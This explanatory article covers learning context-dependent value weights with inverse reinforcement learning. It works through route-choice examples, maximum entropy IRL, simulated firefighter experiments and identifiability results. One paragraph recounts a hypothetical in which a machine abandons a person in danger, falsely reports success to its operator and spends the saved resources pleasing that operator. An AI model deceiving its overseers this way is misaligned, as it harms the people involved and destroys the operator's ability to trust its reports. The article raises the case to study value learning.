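# Learning context-dependent value weights from observed choices with inverse reinforcement learning

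## What are value weights, and what would it mean to learn them?

Value weights are numbers that express how much each consideration counts in a person's choices. A driver picking a route may want to arrive soon, burn little fuel and avoid dangerous roads, but often no single route is best for all three. Weights of 0.6 for efficiency, 0.3 for sustainability and 0.1 for safety would describe a driver who gives up a good deal of the other two to save time. Few people could state their own weights. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods that infer preferences from behaviour by searching for the preferences under which a person's choices make sense.

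The agent is the person or system that makes the choices, and the learner is the system that infers the weights from them. The simplest methods infer one fixed set of weights for each agent. But the same driver may care more about fuel on holiday than when hurrying to a business meeting, so some researchers have begun to treat the weights as a function of context, meaning the circumstances of the choice.

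### Where the idea comes from

One reason to have machines learn values from people is that programmers cannot write them all down. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) gave the example of a superintelligent machine told to cure cancer. That goal does not rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people as test subjects. Adding prohibitions one at a time does not help much, since the machine may find a harmful method that nobody thought to forbid. Soares described human goals as "complex, culturally laden, and context-dependent" and asked how a machine could learn them.

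The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed learning value weights from what people do. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (2022) sets out three principles: a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour. Russell had already raised the technical problem in 1998. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) then defined it as extracting a reward function (a numerical score for what an agent does) from observed, optimal behaviour.

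Economists had been working on nearly the same problem, which they called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both traditions and show that they have converged on similar mathematics. They also explain why estimating preferences is useful even when there is already a record of behaviour. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, so its history provides little evidence about the effects of a lower tax. Economists used Danish car owners' behaviour under the high tax to estimate their preferences, then computed how the same people would behave under other taxes, which a program that only copied past purchases could not have done.

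The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of uses 110 million trips from Google Maps. It raised the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent, using a reward function with 360 million parameters, too many for anyone to read as a statement of what a traveller cares about. Research on value weights aims for a smaller reward function, with one number for each named value.

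Soares doubted that IRL at the time captured the whole problem. Suppose a machine has to take its operator's friend into hiding. It could abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, report that all is well, and use the resources it saved to make the operator's life more pleasant. An operator who trusts the report may prefer this outcome to an honest rescue, but would be horrified to learn the truth. People's choices depend on their beliefs, so a learner that ignores those beliefs can get their preferences wrong. This is less of a problem for a commuter on a familiar road, though the driver may still misjudge the traffic.

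### Choices as sequences

Driving across a city involves a choice at every junction, and each choice limits later ones. The standard description of such a problem is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions, the things the agent can do in them. For each state and action, it gives the probability of every possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

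A reward function assigns a number to each state and action, and in the model, the agent seeks the largest expected total. Many versions discount later rewards, so they count for less than immediate ones. A policy gives the action to take in each state, or a probability for each action. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that results when an agent follows a policy.

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) applies this vocabulary to a road network. A state is a stretch of road in one direction. An action is the choice of the next stretch at the junction, and it always leads to that stretch. A trajectory is a route. The features of each stretch are the average time vehicles take to cross it and the average fuel they burn.

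Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from trajectories, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning takes the reward function as known and searches for a good policy.

### Values, groundings and weights

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues start by treating values as labels, such as "efficiency" or "fairness". The definition of values they borrow, "human abstract concepts that guide behaviour", doesn't specify what a label means in a particular setting. The grounding, written G, defines that meaning through a list of functions, one per value. Each function takes an option and returns a score for how well it serves that value.

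The running example has two routes and two values. Travel time measures efficiency, and fuel consumption measures sustainability. Less of each is better, so every score is negative and a score closer to zero is better. The city route is short but congested. The highway takes slightly longer and uses much less fuel.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
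| City | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

An agent that gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability scores the city route at 2 × (−1.8) + (−2.0) = −5.6 and the highway at 2 × (−2.1) + (−1.2) = −5.4, so it takes the highway, even though efficiency alone favours the city. The highway is worse by only 0.3 on efficiency, which the weight doubles to 0.6, and better by 0.8 on sustainability. In a weighted sum, a large advantage on a less important value can make up for a small disadvantage on a more important one. Some other models rank values strictly and use lower-ranked values only to break ties. Under such a model, an agent that ranked efficiency first would drive through the city.

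The agent's value system is its ranking of the options, here the highway above the city. The weights, written W, represent that ranking through the sum W·G, and many sets of numbers represent it equally well. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number changes no choice, so by convention the weights are non-negative and sum to one, and (2, 1) becomes (2/3, 1/3). Even with this convention, many different weights fit the example. The two routes tie when the efficiency weight is 8/11, or about 0.73. Any driver with a lower efficiency weight takes the highway, so a learner who sees only this trip cannot tell a weight of 0.7 from a weight of 0.1.

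Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that the weights also depend on the units of the scores. Suppose someone measures fuel in units twice as large, so that the sustainability scores shrink to −1.0 and −0.6. With weights of 2 and 1, the city now totals −4.6 and the highway −4.8, and the choice flips. To describe the original driver in the new units, the two weights would have to be equal. So the statement "efficiency matters twice as much to her as sustainability" has a definite meaning only if we know how both are scored.

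Two routes with a score each do not need a Markov decision process. The connection comes from adding up. If the score of a whole route on each value is the sum of the scores of its stretches, then the weighted total for the route is also a sum over stretches:

W·G(route) = W·R(stretch 1) + W·R(stretch 2) + …

Here R lists the scores of a single stretch, one for each value. The product W·R is an ordinary reward function, which is what IRL is used to infer. Once the grounding is fixed, inferring an agent's reward function only requires finding the few weights in W.

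### The two learning tasks

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues divide the problem into two tasks. In value grounding learning, the learner infers G, which is common to everyone, from judgements by people who know the domain. These people compare how well two options serve a particular value, for example by judging which of two routes is more sustainable and by how much. In value system identification, the learner takes G as given and infers each agent's own W from that agent's choices.

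A researcher could separate these tasks by taking the grounding from questionnaires and learning the weights from behaviour. The learned function only has to rank the options in the same order as the agent does. It doesn't have to be the function the agent used, if the agent used one at all.

This approach assumes that someone has already listed the relevant values and that the agents roughly agree on what each value means (its grounding). Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that agents may not agree. For example, one person may take fairness to mean balanced give and take, while another takes it to mean an equal division of the work. They think the assumption is reasonable where a field has settled its terms, as medicine has to some extent with patient autonomy and beneficence. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based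 Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, add a practical argument that two people's weights can be compared only if they apply to the same thing. That is right, but it shows only that the assumption is useful. Where it is false, a learner that imposes one grounding will record a disagreement about what fairness is as a disagreement about how much fairness matters. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) names multicultural societies as a place where a shared grounding may not exist.

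The remaining assumptions concern the form of the model. Scores must add up along a trajectory, which suits fuel and time but suits safety less well if a cyclist mainly minds the single worst junction. The agent must combine the values by a weighted sum with no negative weights, so it may be indifferent to sustainability but may not prefer waste for its own sake. Finally, values must drive the agent's choices, with needs, habits and errands only breaking ties between options that score equally. This is probably the hardest assumption to accept for real people. For example, if a parent detours past a school every afternoon and the learner has no information about the child, it will assign the parent a low weight on efficiency.

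Another objection comes from psychology. In an influential account by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, people reach moral judgements mostly by quick intuition and seldom by scoring each option. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do not dispute this. They hypothesise that a weighted sum can reproduce the outcomes of human deliberation closely enough to be useful, however people actually reach them, and they leave testing this with real people to future work. Their own experiments used simulated agents, which they had built to choose by weighted sums.

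### Weights that change with context

The idea that priorities shift with circumstances is familiar outside machine learning. In *What Values should an Agent Align with?*, Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues describe someone who generally puts freedom above safety but reverses that order in a pandemic. Their work concerns an earlier step, identifying which values are relevant in a context. In their method, Axies, a small group of people reads opinions from a large written collection on some issue. Software picks each opinion to be as different as possible from the previous ones. The readers name the values they find behind it, and the group then merges its lists.

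Six annotators used Axies to identify values in Dutch citizens' opinions on two subjects, the lifting of COVID-19 measures and local energy policy. The COVID lists included mental health and economic security, and the energy lists included landscape preservation and energy independence. Two raters with training in policy then judged how useful it would be for a policy maker to know citizens' preferences about each value. For each subject, they rated the values from its own lists above those from the other subject's lists and above the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten general values, such as tradition and benevolence. There were only two raters, but the differences were large. Axies produces the list of value labels that value system learning assumes it already has, but it does not estimate how much weight any one person gives to each value.

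For the weights themselves, Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt (2025), in *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems*, offer a definition. In this extended abstract for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the score of option e for agent j in context c is

A_j(c, e) = W_j(c) · G(e)

A context is a set of features that influence the agent's preferences, such as whether a trip is for business or leisure. Each weight is now a function of the context, but the weights still lie between zero and one and sum to one. The grounding G depends on neither the context c nor the agent j, so a litre of fuel counts as the same amount of unsustainability for every driver on every trip.

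Suppose the driver choosing between the two routes has an efficiency weight of 0.8 on business trips and 0.5 on holiday. On business, the city scores −1.84 and the highway −1.92, so the driver goes through the city. On holiday, the scores are −1.90 and −1.65, so the driver takes the highway. No fixed pair of weights strictly favours both choices, because the city requires an efficiency weight above 8/11 and the highway one below it. A learner restricted to fixed weights would have to treat one of the trips as a mistake. Contextual weights can explain both trips, but the learner then has to find a function W_j(c) for each agent instead of a few numbers. The abstract sketches an architecture for doing so and leaves the experiments to later work.

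Value weights can change within a single trajectory as the context changes. In their 2026 article on agents, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues imagine drivers who generally favour efficiency but switch to sustainability when they enter a densely populated area. They see contextual weights as a way to describe more complicated preferences without replacing the readable weighted sum with a neural network that people mostly cannot interpret.

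Context may change what a value means as well as how much weight it gets. Liscio and colleagues point out that privacy can mean freedom from intrusion, or control over how others collect and pass on one's information, and that the second meaning is the one that fits social media. If meaning depends on context, then G should depend on c as well, and a learner that holds G fixed will attribute the whole change in choices to the weights. The abstract by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues lists groundings that vary by context or by agent among the problems still to solve.

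## How does inverse reinforcement learning turn choices into value weights?

Given each option's score on each value, the learner finds the weights that best explain the agent's choices. The earliest methods looked for weights that make the agent's behaviour optimal. Later methods allow the agent to sometimes choose a worse option, and use how often it does so as evidence about the weights.

### Explaining behaviour as optimal

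In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell began with the case where the learner knows the agent's entire policy. They characterised the set of all reward functions for which that policy is optimal. Because the set is large, they picked the reward function that separates the agent's policy most sharply from the alternatives, which linear programming can find efficiently. Another of their algorithms needs only a finite set of trajectories. Having only trajectories is the more common situation with human data, according to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the field.

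Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had the more modest goal of making a machine perform as well as an expert, whether or not it found the expert's reward function. Their main example was highway driving, where a driver trades off speed against following distance, lane changes and many other factors. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently, but they did not believe they could write down how much weight to give each factor.

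Abbeel and Ng's method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and value scores can serve as those features. An agent's expected total reward is then the weighted sum of its average scores across trajectories. (They call these averages feature expectations, and they discount later steps.) Two agents with the same average scores therefore do equally well under any weights, so a learner that matches the expert's averages performs as well as the expert, even if it never recovers the expert's weights.

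The algorithm finds a match by repeated guessing. It starts with an arbitrary policy, looks for weights under which the expert outperforms that policy by the widest margin, and uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights. It adds this policy to a collection, looks for new weights under which the expert beats every policy in the collection, and repeats. It stops when no weights give the expert more than a tiny advantage. Some mixture of the collected policies then has average scores close to the expert's.

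The two-route example shows that an algorithm can match behaviour without learning the values behind it. Suppose a driver always takes the highway, and the learner starts with the city route. The highway is 0.3 worse on efficiency and 0.8 better on sustainability, so the weights that favour it by the widest margin are in the ratio −0.3 to 0.8. The best route under these weights is the highway, so the averages match and the algorithm stops. It has copied the driver's choice but given efficiency a negative weight, which implies that the driver prefers delays. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm may not recover the true reward function. A rule against negative weights would exclude this answer but still allow many others.

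Another difficulty arises when a driver uses both routes. If every choice has to be optimal, the driver must be exactly indifferent between them, which requires an efficiency weight of 8/11. The inferred weight is the same whether the driver takes the city route one day in ten or nine days in ten, even though a driver who rarely takes it probably cares more about fuel than one who usually does.

### The maximum entropy model

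In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) found a way to use those frequencies. They still matched average scores, but asked which probabilities a learner should assign to the routes when many sets of probabilities would match.

Suppose a ring road is also available, with scores exactly halfway between those of the city and the highway. A driver who takes the city on 34% of trips and the highway on 66% has the same average scores as one who takes the ring road on 68% and the highway on 32%, so the averages don't determine how often a driver takes each route. From the distributions that match the averages, Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, −Σ P log P summed over the routes, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. They argued that any other choice would express a preference for some routes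 that the scores do not imply. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, a 2026 paper that uses the method, describes the result as "as random as possible otherwise". In the example, the learner would predict the highway on about half of trips, the ring road on 31% and the city on 19%.

The value weights come out of solving this problem. As the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) sets it out, the learner maximises entropy under two constraints: the probabilities must sum to one, and the average scores must equal the agent's. The standard technique attaches a number, called a multiplier, to each constraint. Let θ be the list of multipliers for the average scores, one per value, and ν the multiplier for the sum of the probabilities. At the maximum, every route satisfies

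−log P(route) − 1 + θ·G(route) + ν = 0

The terms −1 and ν are the same for all routes, so the probability of a route is proportional to exp(θ·G(route)). The multipliers play the part of reward weights. If none of them is negative, dividing them by their sum, β, gives value weights W that sum to one:

P(route) = exp(β W·G(route)) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(β W·G) over all the routes, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. The number β is the agent's choice consistency, which measures how reliably the agent acts on the preferences its weights determine. Consider a driver with weights of 2/3 for efficiency and 1/3 for sustainability. These weights give the highway a score of −1.80 and the city a score of −1.87, so the driver slightly prefers the highway. With β = 1, the driver hardly distinguishes between the routes and takes the city on 48% of trips. That share falls to 34% with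 β = 10 and to 0.1% with β = 100.

### One update on the two routes

To estimate W, the learner searches for the weights that make the observed trips most probable. The logarithm of one trip's probability is β W·G(trip) − log Z. The derivative of the first part with respect to W is β times the trip's scores. The derivative of log Z is β times the average scores that the model predicts. Averaged over all the trips, the gradient, which is the direction in which to change the weights, is

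β × (agent's average scores − model's average scores)

Suppose the driver has weights (2/3, 1/3) and β = 10, and there are only the original two routes. The learner is given β and starts with weights of (1/2, 1/2). With these weights, it predicts that the driver will take the city route on about 8% of trips, but the driver takes it on 34%.

| | Efficiency | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's average scores | −2.00 | −1.47 |
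| Learner's predicted averages | −2.08 | −1.26 |
| Difference | +0.08 | −0.21 |

The driver obtains more efficiency and less sustainability than the learner predicted, so the learner raises the efficiency weight and lowers the sustainability weight. Multiplying the differences by β gives a gradient of about (0.79, −2.11). Adding 0.05 times the gradient to the weights and rescaling them to sum to one gives (0.58, 0.42), which raises the predicted share of city trips to 16%. Two more updates bring the efficiency weight to 0.63 and then 0.66, with predicted shares of 26% and 32%. The updates get smaller as the predicted averages approach the driver's, and they stop at (2/3, 1/3), where the gradient is zero.

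*Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the loss here (the negative log-probability) is convex whenever the reward is linear in its parameters, as W·G is. A learner that keeps reducing a convex loss in small steps cannot get stuck at weights that are better than nearby weights but not the best overall.

The estimate depends on using the right β. If the driver took the highway on every trip, the same updates would push the efficiency weight down to zero, even though the true weight might be 0.7 and the driver very consistent. With β fixed at 10, the model predicts that a driver with a weight of 0.7 would take the city route on 43% of trips, so the updates lower the weight to fit the absence of city trips.

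### Whole routes, chance and taxi drivers

A real road network has far too many routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues work through the network twice instead. The backward pass starts from the destination and computes, for each stretch of road, the sum of exp(β W·G) over all the ways to continue the trip from there. Each possible turn's share of that sum is the probability that the model's driver takes the turn. The forward pass starts from the origin and uses these probabilities to calculate how often the driver would cross each stretch. Multiplying these frequencies by the scores of the stretches and adding up the results gives the averages for the gradient.

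All of this assumes that each action determines what happens next, as a turn at a junction does. When outcomes are partly random, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that weights each action by the average of exp(reward) over its possible outcomes. This makes the modelled agent overvalue gambles. An even chance of a reward of 0 or 10 is worth 5 on average, but the average of exp(0) and exp(10) is about 11,000, while exp(9) is only about 8,100. The modelled agent would therefore prefer the gamble to a certain reward of 9. Ziebart and colleagues offered the approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behaviour. Ziebart's later work uses causal entropy instead. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) explains that "causal" means each action may depend only on the past, so the model cannot use information about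 future random outcomes.

In the first large test of the maximum entropy method, Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns, and learned one set of weights for all the drivers. On 7,403 trips held out of training, the model's most probable route shared on average 79% of its distance with the route the driver took. A model that always predicted the fastest route reached 72%.

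A competing model came closer, reaching 77%. It applied the exponential formula to each turn separately, using the reward of the best route after that turn. This can distort the probabilities. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination, and two of them begin with the same turn. The competing model gives the third route a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each, whereas the maximum entropy model gives each route one third. The taxi weights apply to road features, which Ziebart and colleagues did not group under named values, but the same calculation works when the features are value scores.

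### Learning from preference comparisons

A person can also compare two options directly, without taking either. The usual model for such data is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that someone prefers option A to option B as

p = exp(score of A) / (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B))

This is the maximum entropy formula with only two options, with β absorbed into the scores. To fit the scores, the learner minimises the cross-entropy loss,

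−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is the recorded preference for A and p is the model's prediction. If y is 0.34 and the model predicts 0.08, the loss is about 0.91. It falls to its minimum of 0.64 when the prediction equals 0.34. The minimum is above zero because even a perfect model cannot say in advance which way a divided preference will go on a particular occasion.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn the grounding from comparisons and the weights from demonstrations. They justify this with an example in which an agent can take action a, b or c and always takes a. Any reward function that ranks a highest fits this behaviour, even if it ranks b and c in the wrong order. Such a mistake matters for the grounding because an option that nobody would choose for safety alone may be the best compromise for someone who also cares about time. The learner therefore has to know how safe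 that option is, and comparisons can cover such unchosen options.

The learner also needs to know how much better one option is than another, because a weighted sum sets a loss on one value against a gain on another. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore ask for graded comparisons, in which y expresses the size of a difference through the Bradley-Terry formula rather than a probability. On sustainability, for example, the city scores −2.0 and the highway −1.2, so a perfectly accurate judge would report y = 0.31 for the city against the highway. From this number, the learner can calculate the difference between the scores, log(0.31/0.69) = −0.8. If the judge said only that the highway was more sustainable, the learner could not recover the size of the difference.

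The case for learning the weights from demonstrations is mostly practical. Comparisons take up experts' time, whereas Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues expect records of ordinary behaviour to be fairly easy to obtain. The learner also has much less to find out once the grounding is known, because one number per value then determines the agent's ranking of every option, including those the agent never takes. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' later algorithm for societies can also learn the weights from comparisons alone, together with the grounding. Each simulated agent compares pairs of trajectories, first on each value separately and then overall. The algorithm sorts the agents into groups with similar weights while learning a policy for each group.

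### The two algorithms step by step

The first algorithm of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learns the grounding one value at a time, using a neural network that maps the features of a state and action to a score.

1. Start the network with arbitrary parameters.
2. Draw a batch of graded comparisons for the value in question.
3. For each pair of trajectories, add up the network's scores along each one and put the totals into the Bradley-Terry formula to get a predicted p.
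4. Adjust the parameters to reduce the cross-entropy between p and the expert's y.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds, then do the same for the next value.

(The manuscript's listing of step 4 omits the minus sign from the loss. Anyone who implements it literally will train the network in the wrong direction.)

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that this procedure can recover what the second task needs. If the comparisons are exact, the network can represent the true scores, and a chain of comparisons links every trajectory in the data to every other, then at the minimum of the loss, the learned total for each of those trajectories differs from the true one only by a constant. Adding a constant to every option's score on a value, or multiplying the scores on all the values by the same positive number, does not change which option scores highest overall, whatever the weights.

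Multiplying the scores on only one value does change the ranking, which could cause problems with real experts. Few people could report that one route is preferable to another to the degree 0.31, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that people rate each trajectory on a numerical scale and that the learner compute y from the two ratings. The difference between the ratings then becomes the difference between the scores. If raters use the whole scale for safety but stay near the middle for sustainability, the safety scores will be spread further apart than the sustainability scores. The learner will then give an agent a lower safety weight than if raters had used both scales alike, even though the agent's choices are the same.

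The second algorithm uses the learned grounding to find one agent's weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues adapted it from deep maximum entropy IRL, which trains a neural network as the reward function. They replaced the deep network with a single layer that has one weight per value.

1. Start with arbitrary weights between zero and one.
2. Count how often the agent takes each action in each state.
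3. Compute the reward W·R of every state and action.
4. Find the policy that the maximum entropy model predicts for this reward. The procedure, soft value iteration, is a version of the backward pass. It gives every action some probability, and a higher one if more reward lies ahead.
5. Calculate how often this policy would take each action in each state, up to a fixed number of steps.
6. Subtract the policy's frequencies from the agent's, multiply each difference by the value scores of that state and action, and add up the results. Move the weights a small step in that direction.
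7. Return to step 3 and continue for a set number of rounds.

The sum in step 6 is the agent's average value scores minus the model's, so this is the same update as in the two-route example, with many more states.

### Recovering the weights of simulated firefighters

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested both algorithms on a simulated fire in a high-rise building. The firefighter can evacuate people, contain the fire, attack it aggressively, prepare equipment or gather information. The state includes the fire's intensity, the number of people in the area, the firefighter's health, and whether the equipment and the information are adequate. The published article describes 400 states and five actions, while the accepted manuscript describes 1,200 states and seven actions, but both report the same results.

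The two values are professionalism, which means following good practice, and proximity, which means saving as many lives as possible, no matter what it takes. Evacuating people normally scores 1 on proximity if anyone is left to evacuate, but its professionalism score falls as the fire gets more intense. Containing the fire normally scores 0.8 on professionalism and 0.2 on proximity. Any action that leaves the firefighter incapacitated scores −1 on both values.

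To learn the grounding, the learner received 10,000 graded comparisons per value, calculated from the true scores. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues then drew 1,000 random pairs of trajectories and checked whether the learned scores ranked each pair as the true scores did. They repeated the check for six weightings of the two values. The rankings agreed in 98.7% to 99.5% of cases. Two trajectories counted as tied if their totals differed by less than 0.04.

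They then simulated six agents, whose weights on professionalism ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. When the learner had the true grounding, it recovered all the weights to three decimal places. With the learned grounding, every estimated weight was within about 0.002 of its true value. For example, the learner estimated weights of (0.401, 0.601) for the agent whose true weights were (0.4, 0.6). The learned weights and grounding together predicted more than 99% of the test comparisons for each agent.

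These results come from very favourable conditions. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues built the agents and knew their policies, so they calculated the exact frequency of every action in every state and gave the learner these frequencies. The learner did not have to estimate them from a sample of trajectories. The researchers also generated the agents' policies by soft value iteration, the same procedure the learner uses to predict behaviour, so the learner's model of how the agents choose was exactly right, including the value of β.

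When the learner is also given the true grounding, the gradient is exactly zero at the true weights. Recovering them confirms that the optimisation works, but is little evidence of how well it would work on a few dozen trips by a real person. The result with the learned grounding is more informative because errors in the learned scores barely affected the weights. The weights are also better evidence than the 99% accuracy, because a learner with poor weights will still rank a pair correctly if one trajectory is better on both values. In a second simulation, on a road network, the learner correctly predicted at least 95% of comparisons for every agent even though some of its weights were clearly wrong.

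## When do choices determine the weights, and when do many weights fit?

Two different sets of weights can lead an agent to behave in exactly the same way, in which case no amount of observation can distinguish them. Weights are identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of it would determine a single set. The simplest case is an agent whose weights never change, observed by a learner with a correct model of how the agent chooses.

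### From one pair of routes to several

In the example of the city and the highway, let w be the driver's efficiency weight, so that 1 − w is the sustainability weight. The city is better by 0.3 on efficiency and worse by 0.8 on sustainability, so its total exceeds the highway's by

0.3w − 0.8(1 − w) = 1.1w − 0.8

If the driver always takes a route with the highest total, a trip on the highway shows only that w is at most 8/11, and a thousand more such trips would not narrow that range.

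A driver who chooses with some noise reveals more. In the maximum entropy model, the logarithm of the odds of taking the city is β(1.1w − 0.8), where w is the efficiency weight. With enough trips, the learner can estimate this number accurately. It is about −0.67 for a driver who takes the city 34% of the time. But this number alone does not determine both β and w. A driver with β = 10 and w = 0.667 takes the city on 34% of trips, and so does a less consistent driver with β = 2 and w = 0.424. Every efficiency weight from 0 up to just below 8/11 fits with some value of β. The updates in the earlier example found the weight of 2/3 only because the learner was given β = 10.

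To tell these drivers apart, the learner needs a choice with a different trade-off. Suppose each driver also regularly chooses between a tunnel and a bypass, and the tunnel is better by 0.5 on efficiency and worse by 0.4 on sustainability. The log-odds of taking the tunnel are β(0.9w − 0.4), and the two drivers take it at different rates.

| Driver | Takes the city, not the highway | Takes the tunnel, not the bypass |
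|---|---|---|
| β = 10, w = 0.667 | 34% | 88% |
| β = 2, w = 0.424 | 34% | 49% |

Only one combination of β and w fits both shares. An extra option like the ring road from the earlier example doesn't help, because its scores are halfway between the city's and the highway's. It offers the same trade-off at half the size, so the learner could have predicted how often the driver would take it. But if one route is better than another by 0.2 on both values, the log-odds of choosing it are 0.2β whatever the weights are. Choices between them determine β, and choices between the city and the highway then determine w.

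With m values, the learner has to find β and m − 1 free weights, which amounts to finding the m numbers in the product βW. Each pair of options a and b supplies one linear equation:

log [P(a) / P(b)] = βW·(G(a) − G(b))

The choices determine the weights, whatever the weights are, if m of the score differences G(a) − G(b) are linearly independent, where m is the number of values. If the learner already knows β, m − 1 suitable pairs can be enough, because the weights sum to one.

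If an agent never errs, its choices constrain the weights only through inequalities. If such a driver takes the highway on one trip and the tunnel on the other, w lies between 4/9 and 8/11 (roughly 0.44 and 0.73). Observing more trade-offs would narrow the range.

Even when the span condition holds, the weights can be hard to recover in practice if the options offer nearly the same trade-off. If the tunnel had been better by 0.31 and worse by 0.8, nearly the same trade-off as the city offers, the two drivers would have taken it on 35% and 34% of trips. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) makes the same point about rewards in general. The learner has to solve a system of linear equations, and when these are nearly redundant, small errors in the estimated behaviour cause large errors in the recovered reward.

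### What remains ambiguous without a grounding

Most of the theory concerns a harder problem, in which the learner has no grounding and may assign any reward to any state and action. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) lists several reasons why optimal behaviour does not determine the reward function. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, including the observed one. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number does not change any choice. Even apart from these cases, the observed behaviour may be optimal under two quite different rewards, just as a trip on the highway is optimal under many weights.

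Another ambiguity, potential-based shaping, is less obvious. Pick any stretch of road, add 5 to the reward for entering it and subtract 5 from the reward for leaving it. Every route through that stretch gains 5 and loses 5, so its total stays the same. A learner therefore cannot tell whether a driver dislikes crossing a bridge or dislikes the turn that leads onto it. In general, shaping takes any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and replaces the reward for moving from state s to state s′ with

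R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. The added terms cancel along a trajectory, except those that depend on where the trajectory starts and ends.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly how much ambiguity about the reward remains when a learner has unlimited data of a particular kind. The table gives the results for the case where each action has one certain outcome, as on a road network. It omits rewards for steps the agent could never take, which no data can determine.

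| Unlimited data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| The policy of an agent that takes all the best actions and no others | Any change that keeps the same actions best in every state |
| The policy of a maximum entropy agent with known β | Potential-based shaping |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories, known β | Shaping with the same Φ at every possible starting state |
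| Noisy comparisons of parts of trajectories, known β | None |
| Error-free comparisons of parts of trajectories | At least multiplication by a positive number, and more in some environments |

Error-free comparisons are less informative than noisy ones. If someone always prefers the better option, a learner finds out the order of the options but not how far apart they are in value. If mistakes become more common as the options get closer in value, the rate of mistakes measures the distance. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form, and many other kinds of noise would not reveal distances.

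A fixed grounding rules out most of these ambiguities. If the reward must equal W·R, with non-negative weights that sum to one, the learner can make it constant only if some such weighted combination of the scores is constant. The sum-to-one convention prevents the weights from being rescaled, so any change of scale goes into β. Shaping remains possible only where changing the weights changes the totals of all competing routes by the same amount.

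This can happen by accident. Suppose someone adds a third value, ease of cycling, and scores each stretch of road by its net descent, which is its starting height minus its ending height. These scores are a case of shaping, with Φ equal to minus the height. They add up to the same total on every route from a cyclist's home to the office, so the score differences on this value are all zero and the differences cannot span all three values. Unless β is known, the learner cannot infer anything about this value's weight from the cyclist's choice of route. Counting only the uphill parts would avoid the problem, since routes can differ in total climb.

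The span condition covers every ambiguity that a grounding leaves when agents choose with maximum entropy noise. If agents never err, the grounding narrows a huge set of possible rewards to a range of possible weights, but usually doesn't determine the weights uniquely.

### Theorems for unrestricted rewards

*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes weak from strong identifiability. A reward is weakly identifiable if the learner can recover the difference in total reward between any two trajectories from the same starting state. It is strongly identifiable if the learner can recover the reward of every state and action, up to one constant added to all of them.

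They prove that a maximum entropy agent's reward is always weakly identifiable if the agent starts from one fixed state and each action has one certain outcome. The proof uses the formula for route probabilities, in which the logarithm of the ratio of two trajectories' probabilities equals the difference between their total rewards. To learn value weights on a road network, the learner needs only these differences. If β is known, they give W·(G(a) − G(b)) for every pair of routes, and the span condition then determines whether W is unique.

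Strong identifiability also requires the trajectories to be varied enough. Kim and colleagues describe a matrix with a row for each possible trajectory and a column for each state-action pair, where each entry counts how often the trajectory visits that pair. Without discounting, a weakly identifiable reward is strongly identifiable if this matrix has full rank, because the learner can then solve for the individual rewards. A grounding leaves far fewer unknowns, since the learner solves for one weight per value instead of one reward per state-action pair.

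Random transitions can prevent even weak identification. In an example by Kim and colleagues, every action sends the agent to a state picked uniformly at random. One state carries 10 more reward than the others, but the agent can't make a visit to it more likely, so its best policy is to act at random. That would also be its best policy if all the states had the same reward.

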